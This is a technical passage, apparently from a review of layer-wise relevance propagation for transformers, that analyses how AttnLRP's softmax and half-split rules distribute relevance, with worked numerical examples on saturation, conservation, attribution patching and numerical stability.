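$$R_{Z_1} = Z_1 A_1 A_2\, (g_1 - g_2) \approx 10 \times 0.000045 \times 1 = 0.00045 .$$

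The bias terms absorb nearly all the rest. But masking key 1 would move all attention to key 2 and lower the output from about 4 to 2. The 2 units on the first value equal this drop only by coincidence. If the second value were 3, masking key 1 would lower the output by about 1, but the first value would still receive 2 units.

The problem appears well before a score of 10. In the table, the second score stays at 0:

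| First score | Relevance of first score | Drop in output if the score becomes 0 | Drop in output if key 1 is masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 1.46 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.76 | 1.76 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.91 | 1.91 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 1.99 |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

Only half of the relevance went to the attention weights, so it is fair to compare their relevance with half of each drop. At a score of 1, the rule gives 0.20, while half the drop to zero is 0.23. Beyond a score of about 1.5, the relevance falls while the true effect keeps growing.

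*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) points out that when only one key varies, the softmax is a sigmoid of its score, an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends. If the actual score is on the flat upper end, the slope there doesn't reflect how steep the curve is at lower scores. Tokens that receive almost no attention are on the flat lower end, where the slope likewise misses the steep part above. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a small attention weight α becomes large only after its score has risen by about log(1/α), which is 10 for key 2.

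A score's relevance can also vanish when the attended values are alike. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, with three tokens that have weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values 1, 1 and 0. Suppressing either of the first two tokens leaves the output at 1, because the other takes over its attention, an effect they call attention self-repair. Suppressing both lowers the output. They found self-repair in every input they examined, averaging between 65 and 1,200 cases per input depending on the model and dataset.

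In this example the rule gives the correct effect of removing either token alone, but not of removing both. With scores of 10 and 0 and values of 4 and 2, it is wrong even for removing a single token.

### Adding the same number to every score

The softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Scores of (0, 0) and (10, 10) both give weights of 0.5 and 0.5, and with values 4 and 2 both give an output of 3. In both cases the attention weights receive 1 and 0.5 units of relevance, so the brackets are $D_1 = 0.25$ and $D_2 = -0.25$. Multiplying by the scores gives relevances of (0, 0) for the first pair and (2.5, −2.5) for the second.

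The sum is zero in both cases. In general, the brackets of a row cancel because the weights sum to one:

$$\sum_i D_i = \sum_i R_{A_i} - \Big(\sum_i A_i\Big) \sum_k R_{A_k} = 0 .$$

Adding a constant $c$ to every score changes neither the weights nor the brackets, so

$$\sum_i (Z_i + c)\, D_i = \sum_i Z_i D_i + c \sum_i D_i = \sum_i Z_i D_i .$$

A common shift therefore moves relevance between the scores without changing their total.

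To find out what reaches the tokens, we need to know where the shift comes from. Some models add a learned bias vector to every key. Its dot product with a given query is the same for all keys, so it adds the same number to every score in the row. Following the relevance $Z_i D_i$ through the half-split rule, with ε at zero, gives

$$R_{Q_r} = \frac{Q_r}{2\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_i K_{ir} D_i, \qquad R_{K_{ir}} = \frac{Q_r K_{ir}}{2\sqrt{d_k}}\, D_i .$$

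The score has cancelled. If we add a bias $u_r$ to every key, the sum for the query grows by $u_r \sum_i D_i$, which is zero. The relevance of each key does change, but the epsilon-rule then divides it between the bias and the token vector. With $K_{ir} = \sum_b W^K_{rb} x_{ib} + u_r$, the token's component $x_{ib}$ receives

$$\sum_r \frac{W^K_{rb}\, x_{ib}}{K_{ir}}\, R_{K_{ir}} = \sum_r \frac{Q_r\, W^K_{rb}\, x_{ib}}{2\sqrt{d_k}}\, D_i ,$$

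which does not contain $u_r$. The bias absorbs the extra relevance. A key that serves several queries collects relevance from all of them, and the same cancellation applies to each contribution.

In the example, suppose the query is 1, the tokens contribute nothing to the keys, and a key bias of 10 produces the scores (10, 10). The keys receive 1.25 and −1.25 units of relevance, and the bias absorbs all of it. The query receives 1.25 − 1.25 = 0. The tokens therefore receive no relevance along the query-key path, just as they would with scores of (0, 0).

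This independence requires the bias to keep its relevance. Spreading that relevance over the inputs afterwards, to make the token relevances sum to the output, makes them depend on the shift again. The independence also fails if the tokens supply the shift. If both keys are 10 without any bias, the tokens receive the 1.25 and −1.25. The signs are defensible, because setting the first key to zero would lower the output from 3 to about 2, and setting the second to zero would raise it to about 4. With a key bias of 10, removing the tokens' contribution to the keys would not change the output.

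Relevance at the tokens is therefore less arbitrary than relevance at the scores. A key bias can change the relevance of individual scores without changing what the model computes.

### Two errors attributed to the rule

You and colleagues hold the softmax rule partly responsible for AttnLRP's poor agreement with leave-one-out scores. They describe two kinds of error.

They call one of them structural bias. Equal scores still produce uniform, nonzero attention, and You and colleagues write that LRP then spreads relevance evenly across the inputs, even where removing any one input would change little. The formula does not do this. If every score equals $c$, then

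$$R_{Z_i} = c \Big( R_{A_i} - \frac{1}{N} \sum_k R_{A_k} \Big) .$$

At $c = 0$ every score receives zero relevance. At any other value the relevances sum to zero, so they can be equal only if they are all zero. The description fits rules that distribute the bias term's relevance over the scores. It may also fit the value path, where uniform attention over similar values produces similar relevances. But the frozen-attention rule sends twice as much relevance along that path, so an even spread there cannot explain why freezing the weights would agree better with leave-one-out.

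The other is linearisation error, which certainly occurs in the saturated head. But You et al. argue that it occurs in flat attention, where the scores are large but similar, because the slopes there distinguish poorly between inputs and don't capture the large effect of removing one.

For a single head this can be checked exactly. Masking token $i$ removes $A_i V_i$ from the output and divides what remains by $1 - A_i$, so that the other weights again sum to one. For a head with a single output component, the output falls by

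$$O - \frac{O - A_i V_i}{1 - A_i} = \frac{A_i (V_i - O)}{1 - A_i} .$$

If the head's output is the quantity we explain, the bracket in the softmax rule is $D_i = A_i (V_i - O)/2$, which is half the masking effect multiplied by $1 - A_i$. The linearisation is therefore most accurate when attention is flat over many tokens and least accurate when it is concentrated. When attention is flat over 100 tokens, $1 - A_i$ is 0.99 and the slope is almost exactly right. For a weight of 0.99995, the slope is too small by a factor of about 22,000.

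Flat attention can still produce a bad explanation, because the rule multiplies the bracket by the score. With scores of (10, 10) and values of 4 and 2, masking the first token lowers the output by 1 and masking the second raises it by 1, while the score relevances are 2.5 and −2.5. With scores of (0, 0), masking has the same effects, but both relevances are zero. The slopes distinguish the two tokens equally well in both cases. The relevances don't match the masking effects because gradient times input compares a score with zero, whereas masking is equivalent to setting it to minus infinity.

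You et al. do have evidence of a problem. In their tests, freezing the attention weights improved agreement with leave-one-out most in the middle and later layers, several of which had flatter attention. They computed the leave-one-out scores by masking tokens in the attention layers, so the formula above describes the direct effect in each head but not its downstream effects. Large scores in those layers, or a few concentrated heads among the flat ones, could explain the result better than flatness. The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of the softmax rule, because freezing the weights doubles the relevance sent to the values too.

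### A positive-only rule for vision models

For vision transformers, whose relevances tend to be noisy, Achtibat and colleagues offer a variant that keeps only positive contributions. Write $J_{ki}$ for the slope of weight $k$ with respect to score $i$, and a superscript plus for the positive part of a number. The rule is

$$R_{Z_i} = \sum_k \frac{(J_{ki} Z_i)^+}{\sum_l (J_{kl} Z_l)^+ + b_k^+}\, R_{A_k} .$$

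With scores of (10, 10), the first weight has linear terms of 2.5 and −2.5 and a bias term of 0.5. The rule discards the negative term and gives the first score 2.5/3 of the weight's one unit of relevance, or 0.83. The same calculation gives the second score 0.42. These amounts are smaller in magnitude than 2.5 and −2.5, and they cannot exceed the relevance that arrived.

However, the variant no longer reflects the competition between scores. Attention to the less useful token now counts in favour of the output, although masking that token would raise the output. The sum also changes when all scores shift by the same amount, since it is 1.25 here and 0 for scores of (0, 0). If the shift comes from a key bias, half of the 1.25 goes to the query, so the relevance of the tokens also depends on the shift. Saturation remains a problem too, since the first score receives about 0.0009 for scores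 of 10 and 0 and values of 4 and 2.

Achtibat and colleagues report that the variant can improve faithfulness further but requires more computation. Where efficiency matters, they recommend freezing the attention weights in vision transformers instead, because they found little difference in faithfulness on standard vision models.

### Raising the temperature

Saturation blocks more of the relevance at the end of a classifier, where a softmax turns logits into probabilities, than it does in attention. In attention, half of the relevance reaches the tokens through the values, but at the output all of it has to pass through the softmax. If the model gives two classes logits of 10 and 0 and we explain the probability of the first, only 0.00045 of the 0.99995 units of relevance reaches the logits.

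Achtibat and colleagues suggest dividing the output logits by a temperature above 1 before the softmax, which flattens the distribution. At a temperature of 5, the first output logit receives 0.21 units instead of 0.00045. At 20 it receives 0.12, so the result depends on a setting that the model does not determine. The method also explains a less confident prediction than the model made. Achtibat and colleagues did not test the suggestion. Their experiments avoided the problem by removing the output softmax and explaining the output logit.

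Edin and colleagues apply the same idea inside attention. Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), keeps the forward pass unchanged but computes the softmax's slopes for the backward pass at a temperature of 2. For scores of 10 and 0, this raises the product $A_1 A_2$ from 0.000045 to 0.0066. Their main aim was to correct for self-repair. A flatter distribution gives more weight to tokens whose values differ from those of the attended ones, so the slopes no longer cancel. GIM also halves the gradient at products, as AttnLRP does.

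The higher temperature had mixed results. Edin and colleagues removed one component of GIM at a time and measured how far the model's prediction fell when they deleted the highest-ranked tokens. On a question-answering dataset with Gemma-2 2B, this score was 0.59 for the full method, 0.53 without the temperature change and 0.09 without the halving. With Qwen-2.5 1.5B, removing the temperature change improved the score on five of six datasets. They had chosen the temperature using Gemma-2 2B on two of those datasets, so it may not suit other models. They also caution that GIM assumes a change will affect all the interacting scores together, which is not always true.

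### Recomputing the softmax exactly

Another approach is to compute the new attention weights directly, without using the softmax's slope. Kramár and colleagues do this for activation patching, which replaces one quantity inside a model with its value from a second prompt and measures the change in the output. Because this takes a separate run for every quantity, researchers often use attribution patching, which multiplies the difference between the two values by the gradient. Attribution patching covers all quantities in one backward pass, but its estimates for queries and keys depend on the softmax's slope, which is nearly zero when the softmax is saturated.

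Kramár and colleagues tested attribution patching on the language model Pythia-12B with two prompts, one naming Barcelona and Spain and the other Beijing and China. It ranked many influential queries and keys far too low, and in many of these cases the replacement had changed the attention weights substantially. Their correction recomputes the weights after the replacement and uses the gradient only from there on:

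$$\text{estimated change} = \sum_k \big( A_k^{\text{new}} - A_k \big)\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial A_k} .$$

Suppose a replacement key lowers the first score in the saturated head from 10 to 0. Both weights become 0.5. The derivatives of the output with respect to the weights are the values 4 and 2. Multiplying each weight's change by its derivative gives an estimate of −0.49995 × 4 + 0.49995 × 2, or about −1. This equals the true change because the head's output is linear in its weights. The ordinary gradient estimate is −0.0009.

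Replacing a query changes one row of scores, so all the queries together need about one extra attention computation. Replacing a key changes one score in every row that attends to it, and recomputing those rows separately for each key would take a number of operations proportional to the cube of the text's length. But when one score changes, the other weights in its row all scale by the same factor, so they needn't be recomputed from scratch. Kramár and colleagues give a version in which the number of operations grows with the square of the length, and the corrections for queries and keys together take less computation than two forward passes. In the Barcelona test, this step removed most of the errors in the ranking of attention components.

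The correction cannot directly replace the softmax Taylor rule. It requires a second prompt, and its estimates are effects of separate replacements, which need not sum to any particular total. It also covers only the queries and keys, so components in earlier layers still depend on the ordinary gradient. Turning it into a propagation rule would require choosing reference scores and deciding how to divide the exact change among them.

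Later work questions whether correcting the softmax is enough. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that most of the error in attribution patching arises in the layers after the replaced component. They add a second-order term, which describes how the gradient itself changes and therefore includes the curvature of all later layers. For a change δ in the component and the matrix $H$ of second derivatives, the estimate becomes

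$$\nabla f \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H\, \delta .$$

This calculation needs one more backward pass. For larger changes, the method splits δ into several steps and repeats the calculation at each. On a task where Llama-3.1-8B had to complete a sentence with the right name, the error on the five most influential attention heads fell from 19.8% to 8.4% with one step and to 3.5% with five. On the same task with Pythia-410M, one step raised the error from 22.3% to 47.5%, but five steps reduced it to 18.0%.

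Second-order corrections also struggle with saturation, because the curvature is nearly zero where the slope is. For the drop in score from 10 to 0, a single second-order step gives an estimate of −0.0054. Five steps give −0.90, close to the true −1, because the later steps reach the steep part of the curve. Zhang and Wang also call local fixes such as the query-key correction incomplete, but they did not include that correction in their comparison. Their evidence that local curvature predicts the error poorly comes from the activation functions of neurons, whereas the query-key correction recomputes the softmax exactly and does not rely on local curvature. They did test GIM, which estimated the effects of individual components worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. This result is consistent with GIM's aim of estimating joint effects.

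*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) takes a more empirical approach, patching a small number of well-chosen components exactly and using their errors to correct the gradient estimates for the rest. It does this because a few components cause most of the error, and a given component's error tends to be similar across prompts for the same task.

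## One attention head worked through with numbers

The half-split rule and the softmax Taylor rule together determine how much relevance passes back through an attention head. A head small enough to compute by hand shows where that relevance goes and how much reaches the tokens.

The head has one query, $q = (1, 1)$, and two tokens to attend to. Their keys are $k_1 = (\ln 3, 0)$ and $k_2 = (1, -1)$, and their values are the scalars 4 and 2. We leave out the scaling factor $\sqrt{d_k}$, set ε to zero and explain the head's own output.

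### From the output back to the query and keys

The dot products of the query with the keys give attention scores of $\ln 3 \approx 1.099$ and $1 - 1 = 0$. Since $e^{\ln 3} = 3$ and $e^0 = 1$, the attention weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The output is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 2 = 3.5, so there are 3.5 units of relevance to distribute.

The two summands are 3 and 0.5. The half-split rule gives 1.5 units each to token 1's weight and value, and 0.25 units each to token 2's weight and value. The values receive 1.75 units in total and the weights receive 1.75, so all 3.5 units are accounted for at this step.

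The softmax rule compares each weight's relevance with its proportional share of those 1.75 units. For token 1 the share is 0.75 × 1.75 = 1.3125, and its weight has 0.1875 more than that. Token 2's weight has 0.1875 less than its share. Multiplying by the scores gives

$$R_{Z_1} = 1.099 \times 0.1875 \approx 0.206, \qquad R_{Z_2} = 0 \times (-0.1875) = 0 .$$

Token 1's score receives 0.412 units from its own weight and −0.206 from token 2's weight, which decreases as token 1's score rises. The bias terms absorb the rest, 1.088 units from token 1's weight and 0.456 from token 2's. The 0.456 is more than the 0.25 units that token 2's weight had, but adding the −0.206 brings the total back to 0.25.

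Finally, the half-split rule divides the 0.206 units between the query and token 1's key, which get 0.103 each. Token 2's key gets nothing in total, because its score has no relevance to pass on. (Its score is also zero, which causes a division problem that the next section takes up.)

| Step | Relevance in | Relevance passed on | Absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights times values | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
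| Softmax | 1.75 | 0.206 | 1.544 |
| Query times keys | 0.206 | 0.206 | 0 |

The values, query and keys together receive about 1.956 of the 3.5 units of relevance. The softmax absorbs the other 44%, although the head has no learned biases.

### The same head under other rules

The frozen-attention rule assigns all the relevance to the values, and plain gradient times input assigns each quantity its full linear term. The last column of this table shows, for each quantity, how much the output falls when we set only that quantity to zero.

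| Quantity | AttnLRP | Frozen attention | Gradient times input | Drop in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of token 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Value of token 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Query | 0.103 | 0 | 0.412 | 0.5 |
| Key of token 1 | 0.103 | 0 | 0.412 | 0.5 |
| Key of token 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.956 | 3.5 | 4.324 | 4.5 |

Gradient times input comes closest to the drops in the last column. Those drops add up to 4.5 because setting either factor of a product to zero removes the whole product, which is then counted more than once. The total for gradient times input is too high for the same reason. A method that matched every drop exactly therefore could not conserve relevance. The frozen-attention rule conserves relevance by leaving out the query and keys. AttnLRP includes them, but it assigns less than the actual drop to everything that matters in this head, and its total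 falls short of the output.

### The covariance behind the totals

All three totals depend on the same two numbers. For each token, let

$$h_i = \sum_p V_{ip}\, \frac{R_{O_p}}{O_p} ,$$

which measures how much the explained output would rise per unit of extra attention to token $i$, if the other weights stayed the same. (It is twice the $g_i$ of the previous section.) In the example, $h$ is simply the pair of values, 4 and 2. Its average under the attention weights is the relevance $R$ that entered the head, here 3.5.

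Adding up the softmax rule over all scores gives

$$\sum_i R_{Z_i} = \tfrac12 \sum_i A_i Z_i \Big( h_i - \sum_k A_k h_k \Big) = \tfrac12\, \mathrm{Cov}_A(Z, h) .$$

The relevance that leaves the softmax is half the covariance $C$ between the scores and the values' effects on the output, with the attention weights as probabilities. $C$ is positive if tokens with higher scores tend to have values with larger effects. In the example, the average of score times effect is 3.296, and the product of the two averages is 0.824 × 3.5 = 2.884. The difference, $C$, is 0.412, and half of it is the 0.206 found above.

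The values keep half of $R$, so the totals are

$$\text{AttnLRP: } \tfrac12 R + \tfrac12 C, \qquad \text{frozen attention: } R, \qquad \text{gradient times input: } R + 2C .$$

AttnLRP therefore returns exactly as much relevance as it received only if $C = R$, and there is no reason to expect this equality in a trained head. If the head attends almost entirely to one token, or if all the attended values are equally useful, $C$ is close to zero and the softmax absorbs half of the relevance. With the two values swapped, the output is 2.5 and $C$ is −0.412, so only 1.04 units of relevance arrive, or 42%.

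The total can also be too large. If token 2's value is −10 instead of 2, the output is 0.5, but $C$ is 2.88 and 1.69 units arrive. The softmax has absorbed −1.19 units, which means it has added relevance. This happens when values of opposite sign nearly cancel.

Changing the split between weights and values does not solve the problem unless the values get everything. If the weights get a share $a$ and the values get $1-a$, the total is $(1-a)R + aC$, which equals $R$ in every head only for $a = 0$. Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024) prove a more general result in *LibraGrad*. They call a function complete if gradient times input, summed over its inputs and learned biases, equals its value. For a product of two complete functions, this sum is twice the product's value, and giving the factors any two shares that add up to one corrects it. If only one factor is complete, giving that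 factor the full share still works.

The softmax is not complete, so Mehri and colleagues freeze the attention weights. They do split relevance evenly in gated feed-forward layers, where the two branches being multiplied can both be made complete. Their results explain how the half-split rule can conserve relevance at each product but not across the whole head.

### The conservation equation of Ali and colleagues

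The formula for gradient times input is a known result. Ali and colleagues derived it to explain why that method fails on transformers. In the notation used here, with $x_i$ for the tokens that supply keys and values and $x'_j$ for those that supply queries, their Proposition 3.1 is

$$\sum_i R_{x_i} + \sum_j R_{x'_j} = \sum_j R_{O_j} + 2 \sum_j \mathrm{Cov}_j(Z, h) .$$

One covariance comes from the keys and the other from the queries. AttnLRP halves the relevance at two products on this path, which reduces $2C$ to $\tfrac12 C$.

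The proposition unnecessarily assumes that the scores and token vectors both average zero under the attention weights. Without this assumption, Ali and colleagues obtain two separate terms, one with centred scores and one with centred token vectors. Centring either variable is enough to make the average product a covariance, so each term equals the one in the short equation. The example head confirms this, since its averages are 0.824 and 3.5 and the total is still 3.5 + 2 × 0.412 = 4.324.

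Ali and colleagues also compared summed relevances with model outputs. When they froze the attention weights and normalisation, the sums stayed close to the outputs for both a classifier of film-review sentences and the digit classifier on which gradient times input had run almost opposite to the output. They attributed the small remaining gaps to biases.

The reversal on the digits cannot be attributed to the covariance alone, because gradient times input also loses nearly all of its total at each normalisation layer, and the comparison corrected both faults at once. The two faults may combine, since once a normalisation layer has removed most of the total, covariance terms from earlier layers could determine the sign of what remains.

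### What "conserving" means for AttnLRP

Published descriptions of AttnLRP disagree about whether it conserves relevance. Achtibat and colleagues, who count a bias term's relevance as preserved, say their rules for products and normalisation ensure conservation, but they call the softmax rule only stable and faithful. Arras and colleagues write that the softmax rule does not conserve relevance, though their overview table lists AttnLRP among the methods that decompose the logit. By contrast, You and colleagues describe the rules, including the softmax rule, as conserving relevance locally. *HiLRP* contains both descriptions, one in its review of earlier work and the other in its account of its own method.

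The disagreement is mostly about what to count. AttnLRP does not conserve relevance if we count only what reaches the tokens. Adding the relevance of learned biases makes the frozen-attention rule exact, but it doesn't help AttnLRP in the example head. AttnLRP's sum returns to 3.5 only if we also count the softmax's bias term.

Counting the remainder as a recipient of relevance makes conservation almost trivial, because a Taylor expansion plus its remainder always equals the original function. Any method based on such an expansion then conserves relevance, even gradient times input, which leaves a remainder of −0.824 on this head. It is clearer to say that AttnLRP conserves relevance at products, up to ε, but that its softmax rule does not conserve it among the scores.

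The distinction affects how code can be checked. Arras and colleagues point out that under LRP the token relevances sum exactly to the output logit only if all the model's biases are zero, and they suggest using this to test an implementation. The test works for the frozen-attention rule, but a correct implementation of AttnLRP would fail it unless the program also recorded how much relevance each softmax absorbed.

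### Routes through several layers

In a deep model, the halving on the value path compounds across layers. Relevance travels back from the output to an input token along many routes, and at each layer a route passes through attention, the feed-forward part or a skip connection. The relevance on one route is the output's relevance multiplied by the share kept at each step. When ε is zero, these shares depend only on numbers from the forward pass.

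AttnLRP and the frozen-attention rule use the same shares everywhere except in attention, provided that the rest of the network follows the same rules. At each value path, AttnLRP's share is half as large. For a route that takes $m$ value paths and no query-key path, it follows that

$$R_{\text{route}}^{\text{AttnLRP}} = 2^{-m}\, R_{\text{route}}^{\text{frozen}} .$$

Within one head, the halving leaves the ranking of the values unchanged, but across layers it can reverse the ranking of tokens. Suppose the frozen-attention rule gives one token 5 units through two value paths in succession and another token 4 units through one. Along the same routes, AttnLRP halves the first amount twice and the second once, giving 1.25 and 2. Only attention moves information between positions, so relevance has to pass through at least one attention layer to reach any token other than the one at the position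 being explained. The token at that position can also receive relevance through skip connections alone, and AttnLRP does not reduce that relevance.

A query-key path passes through two products, so it is halved twice. A route with $m$ value paths and $n$ query-key paths has $2^{-(m+2n)}$ times the weight it has under gradient times input, if the other layers use the same rules. This repeated halving also makes the half-split rule depend on the order of multiplication.

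This discount is hard to defend as a measure of importance. If three heads in successive layers each attend almost entirely to one token and copy its value forward, with nothing added along the skip connections, the output depends completely on the original token. The frozen-attention rule assigns that token all the relevance, but AttnLRP assigns it only one eighth through the values. Almost no relevance reaches it through the queries and keys, because the softmax is saturated in all three heads.

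The discount also complicates comparisons between the two methods. A difference in their test scores could come from the information in the queries and keys or from the lower weight on long routes. A third rule could separate these effects by halving the relevance of the values, as AttnLRP does, and discarding the other half.

### Totals measured on real models

*HiLRP* measures the loss most directly. In its ablation on 200 images, the softmax Taylor rule retained 0.29 of the relevance and the frozen-attention rule retained 0.82. The loss under the frozen rule must come from other parts of the network, such as biases and the layer that turns image patches into tokens.

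A small share of relevance passing through attention is enough to produce a loss of this size. Suppose a share $s$ of the total relevance passes through attention in each layer and the softmax absorbs half of it. Each layer then keeps a fraction $1 - s/2$ of the total. In a 12-layer model, a ratio of 0.29 to 0.82 corresponds to $s$ of about 17%. This estimate is rough because real covariances are not zero and relevances of opposite sign can cancel.

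*HiLRP* also gives totals for vision transformers that reduce the image's resolution in stages. AttnLRP without rules for these extra operations produced 3.08 times the logit on one model and zero on four others. The paper traces such collapses to normalisation layers that lack a rule of their own, so the zeros are not evidence about the softmax rule. On those four models, the most relevant pixel still lay on the object in 80% to 93% of images. This is an easy test because the objects were large and centred, but it shows that a map can look sensible when its total is meaningless. With frozen attention and rules for the extra operations, the totals at the pixels ranged from 0.13 to 0.77 of the logit, so freezing the attention weights does not guarantee conservation in practice.

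Some relevance also goes to the position embeddings, the vectors that encode each token's position. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) reports that they receive 16.75%, 22.39% and 9.22% of the total in the Tiny, Small and Base versions of the vision transformer DeiT. This share counts as a loss if the sum covers only the token embeddings. Ali and colleagues summed over embeddings that already included position, so their totals contain it.

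All of these measurements of AttnLRP's total come from vision models. The loss could be quite different in a large language model, because it depends on how much relevance passes through attention and on the covariance in each head.

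## Keeping the computation numerically stable

In the worked example, the softmax absorbed 1.544 of the 1.75 units of relevance that reached it. Earlier versions of LRP for transformers avoided this loss by passing all the relevance on to the scores. In a language model, this can make relevance values grow by many orders of magnitude, which is a major reason for letting the softmax absorb some of the relevance.

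### Relevance on a score of zero

Token 2 in that head has a score of zero, but its attention weight is 0.25 and carries 0.25 units of relevance. Suppose we conserve relevance by giving those 0.25 units to the score. The half-split rule then has to divide them among the components of the query (1, 1) and the key (1, −1). These contribute +1 and −1 to the score, so the denominator $2Z + \varepsilon$ contains nothing but ε. With ε = 10⁻⁶, the first component of the query receives

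$$\frac{1}{2 \times 0 + 10^{-6}} \times 0.25 = 250{,}000$$

units, and the second receives −250,000. The two components of the key receive the same amounts. Each pair adds up to zero, so ε has absorbed the 0.25 units after all, and the attempt to conserve them has left four huge numbers behind.

These numbers still cancel if we sum the relevance over a token's whole vector at this layer. They no longer cancel when we propagate them further back, because earlier attention layers take different components of that vector from different tokens.

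Scores close to zero also cause trouble. If the contributions are 1.01 and −1, the score is 0.01 and the 0.25 units become about 12.6 and −12.5. This growth compounds from layer to layer. If the relevance tripled in each of the 32 layers of LLaMa 2-7b, it would be multiplied by about 2 × 10¹⁵ in total.

The softmax Taylor rule avoids the problem because it gives a score $Z$ the relevance $ZD$, where $D$ is the bracketed term in the rule, and the factor $Z$ cancels in the next step.

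Achtibat and colleagues trace the danger to functions that, like the softmax, give a nonzero output for a zero input.

### Earlier rules for the softmax

The simplest way to conserve relevance is the identity rule, which gives each score the relevance of its own attention weight. Achtibat and colleagues attribute the rule to Chefer and colleagues and to Ding et al. (2017), an early application of LRP to attention. Ding et al.'s paper, *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Machine Translation*, measured how much each context word contributed to the hidden states of a translation model. The attribution to Ding et al. is an inference from their skipping all non-linear activation functions. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* rejects the identity rule because the rule ignores the competition between scores.

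Another approach linearises the softmax and spreads the relevance of the bias term evenly over the scores. In the worked head, the bias terms hold 1.544 units of relevance, so each of the two scores gets an extra 0.772. Token 2's score has no other relevance, and the next step turns its 0.772 units into about ±772,000, three times as much as under the identity rule.

Voita and colleagues introduced a version of this rule for transformers in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*. But with their complete method, the relevance would not explode in this example, because they divide by the sum of the positive contributions, which is 1, instead of by the score. The first component would receive all the relevance and the second none. However, if every contribution to a score is negative, the denominator is zero and their rule cannot distribute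 the relevance.

Achtibat and colleagues tested the two softmax rules on LLaMa 2-7b, with AttnLRP's rules in all the other layers. The model read a Wikipedia passage about Mount Everest and a question about how high the climbers got in 1922. Its answer so far ended with "reached 8," and they explained the output logit of the next token, "3", which the model predicted correctly. AttnLRP and the frozen-attention rule gave relevances between −4 and 4. With the identity rule or an evenly spread bias, the relevances ranged from −10¹⁵ to 10¹⁵, and the heatmaps looked like random noise.

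The test used only one passage, but the gap is enormous and is expected from the algebra. It shows that neither softmax rule works when combined with a rule that divides by the score. It doesn't show that the original methods fail, because they used other rules elsewhere. Achtibat and colleagues say that the methods of Voita and Chefer were unstable in preliminary experiments, but they give no figures. Arras and colleagues left both methods out of their comparison, citing that observation as one reason.

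### Dropping the bias term

A third way to conserve relevance is to leave out the bias term and distribute all the relevance in proportion to the linear terms. A score of zero then gets no relevance, because its linear term is zero. Achtibat and colleagues warn that this can flip the sign of relevances, since the linear terms may add up to a negative number even though the attention weight is positive.

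For the softmax, this happens often. The linear terms for weight $k$ add up to

$$\sum_i \frac{\partial A_k}{\partial Z_i} Z_i = A_k \Big( Z_k - \sum_i A_i Z_i \Big),$$

which is negative whenever the token's score is below the row's average, weighted by attention. High scores dominate that average, so in a head that concentrates on a few tokens, most of the others fall below it.

Token 2 in the worked head is one of them. Its weight has linear terms of −0.206 for token 1's score and 0 for its own. With the bias term, token 1's score receives −0.206 units from this weight. The negative sign is correct because raising that score lowers the weight. Without the bias term, token 1's score receives (−0.206)/(−0.206) of the 0.25 units, or +0.25.

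Dropping the bias also moves the division by zero to the case where a token's score equals the weighted average of the scores. For example, two scores of 10 give each weight linear terms of 2.5 and −2.5, which cancel in the denominator and leave only ε. Dividing each term by an ε of 10⁻⁶ multiplies the relevance by 2.5 million in magnitude.

### What the stabiliser can and cannot do

Raising ε to 0.1 would reduce the ±250,000 to ±2.5, but ε would then absorb 9% of the relevance at an ordinary score of 0.5.

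The sign of ε also matters. The formulas in You et al. include it, while Achtibat et al. omit it for brevity. A program that implements the shorter formula as written adds a positive ε to every denominator, so it divides by zero when a denominator is −ε. Many numerical libraries also define the sign of zero as zero, which removes the stabiliser when the denominator is zero. Achtibat et al. avoid this by allowing only −1 and 1 as signs.

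Computing the rules as a modified gradient times input avoids most of these divisions. Arras and colleagues prove that the two methods are equivalent for linear layers when ε is zero. They consider it an advantage to have no denominator, because an explicit stabiliser is somewhat arbitrary and can add noise or dampen the relevance, especially where the denominator is small.

Their proof divides by the layer's output, so it does not cover an output of exactly zero. For an attention score of zero, the two forms give different answers. The explicit form passes nothing on, since the score has no relevance. In the gradient form, the score cancels before any division, and the components receive $\tfrac12 Q_r K_r D$. In the worked head, $D$ is −0.1875 for token 2:

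| Component | Explicit form | Gradient form | Drop in output if set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key of token 2, first | 0 | −0.094 | −0.28 |
| Key of token 2, second | 0 | 0.094 | 0.45 |
| Query, first | 0.103 | 0.009 | 0.04 |
| Query, second | 0 | 0.094 | 0.45 |

The totals agree, at 0 for the key and 0.103 for the query. But the explicit form assigns relevance to the wrong component of the query and doesn't show that the two components of the key have opposing effects. The gradient form gives all four components the correct sign and ranks them correctly.

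The discrepancy shrinks quickly as the score moves away from zero. At a score of 0.001, with ε at 10⁻⁶, the explicit form is only 0.05% lower. The discrepancy will therefore rarely change a heatmap over tokens, though it could mislead someone who studies single components of queries and keys.

The gradient form still contains one division, because the rule for activation functions uses the ratio of output to input. Common functions such as GELU and SiLU output zero when the input is zero, which makes the ratio 0/0. Arras and colleagues suggest treating the output as a constant in that case, so that no relevance passes through. The identity rule for the softmax does not work in gradient form either, because assigning 0.25 units to a score of zero would require an infinite gradient.

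### Number formats

This kind of explosion comes from the rule, not from rounding, so higher precision does not prevent it, and the relevances would still be ±250,000 in double precision. Low precision can make the consequences worse. The largest finite number in float16, a common 16-bit format, is 65,504, so these relevances would become infinite, and adding positive and negative infinity gives NaN ("not a number").

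Achtibat and colleagues ran all their computations in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with a much wider range than float16 but fewer significant digits. Numbers around 250,000 fit within its range, but neighbouring values there are 1,024 apart, so adding an ordinary relevance of 4 would change nothing.

For the language model Mixtral 8x7b, they also stored the linear layers' weights as 4-bit integers but still computed in bfloat16. They left open how this quantisation affects relevances. It could affect them in two ways, because it changes both the model and the arithmetic of the explanation.

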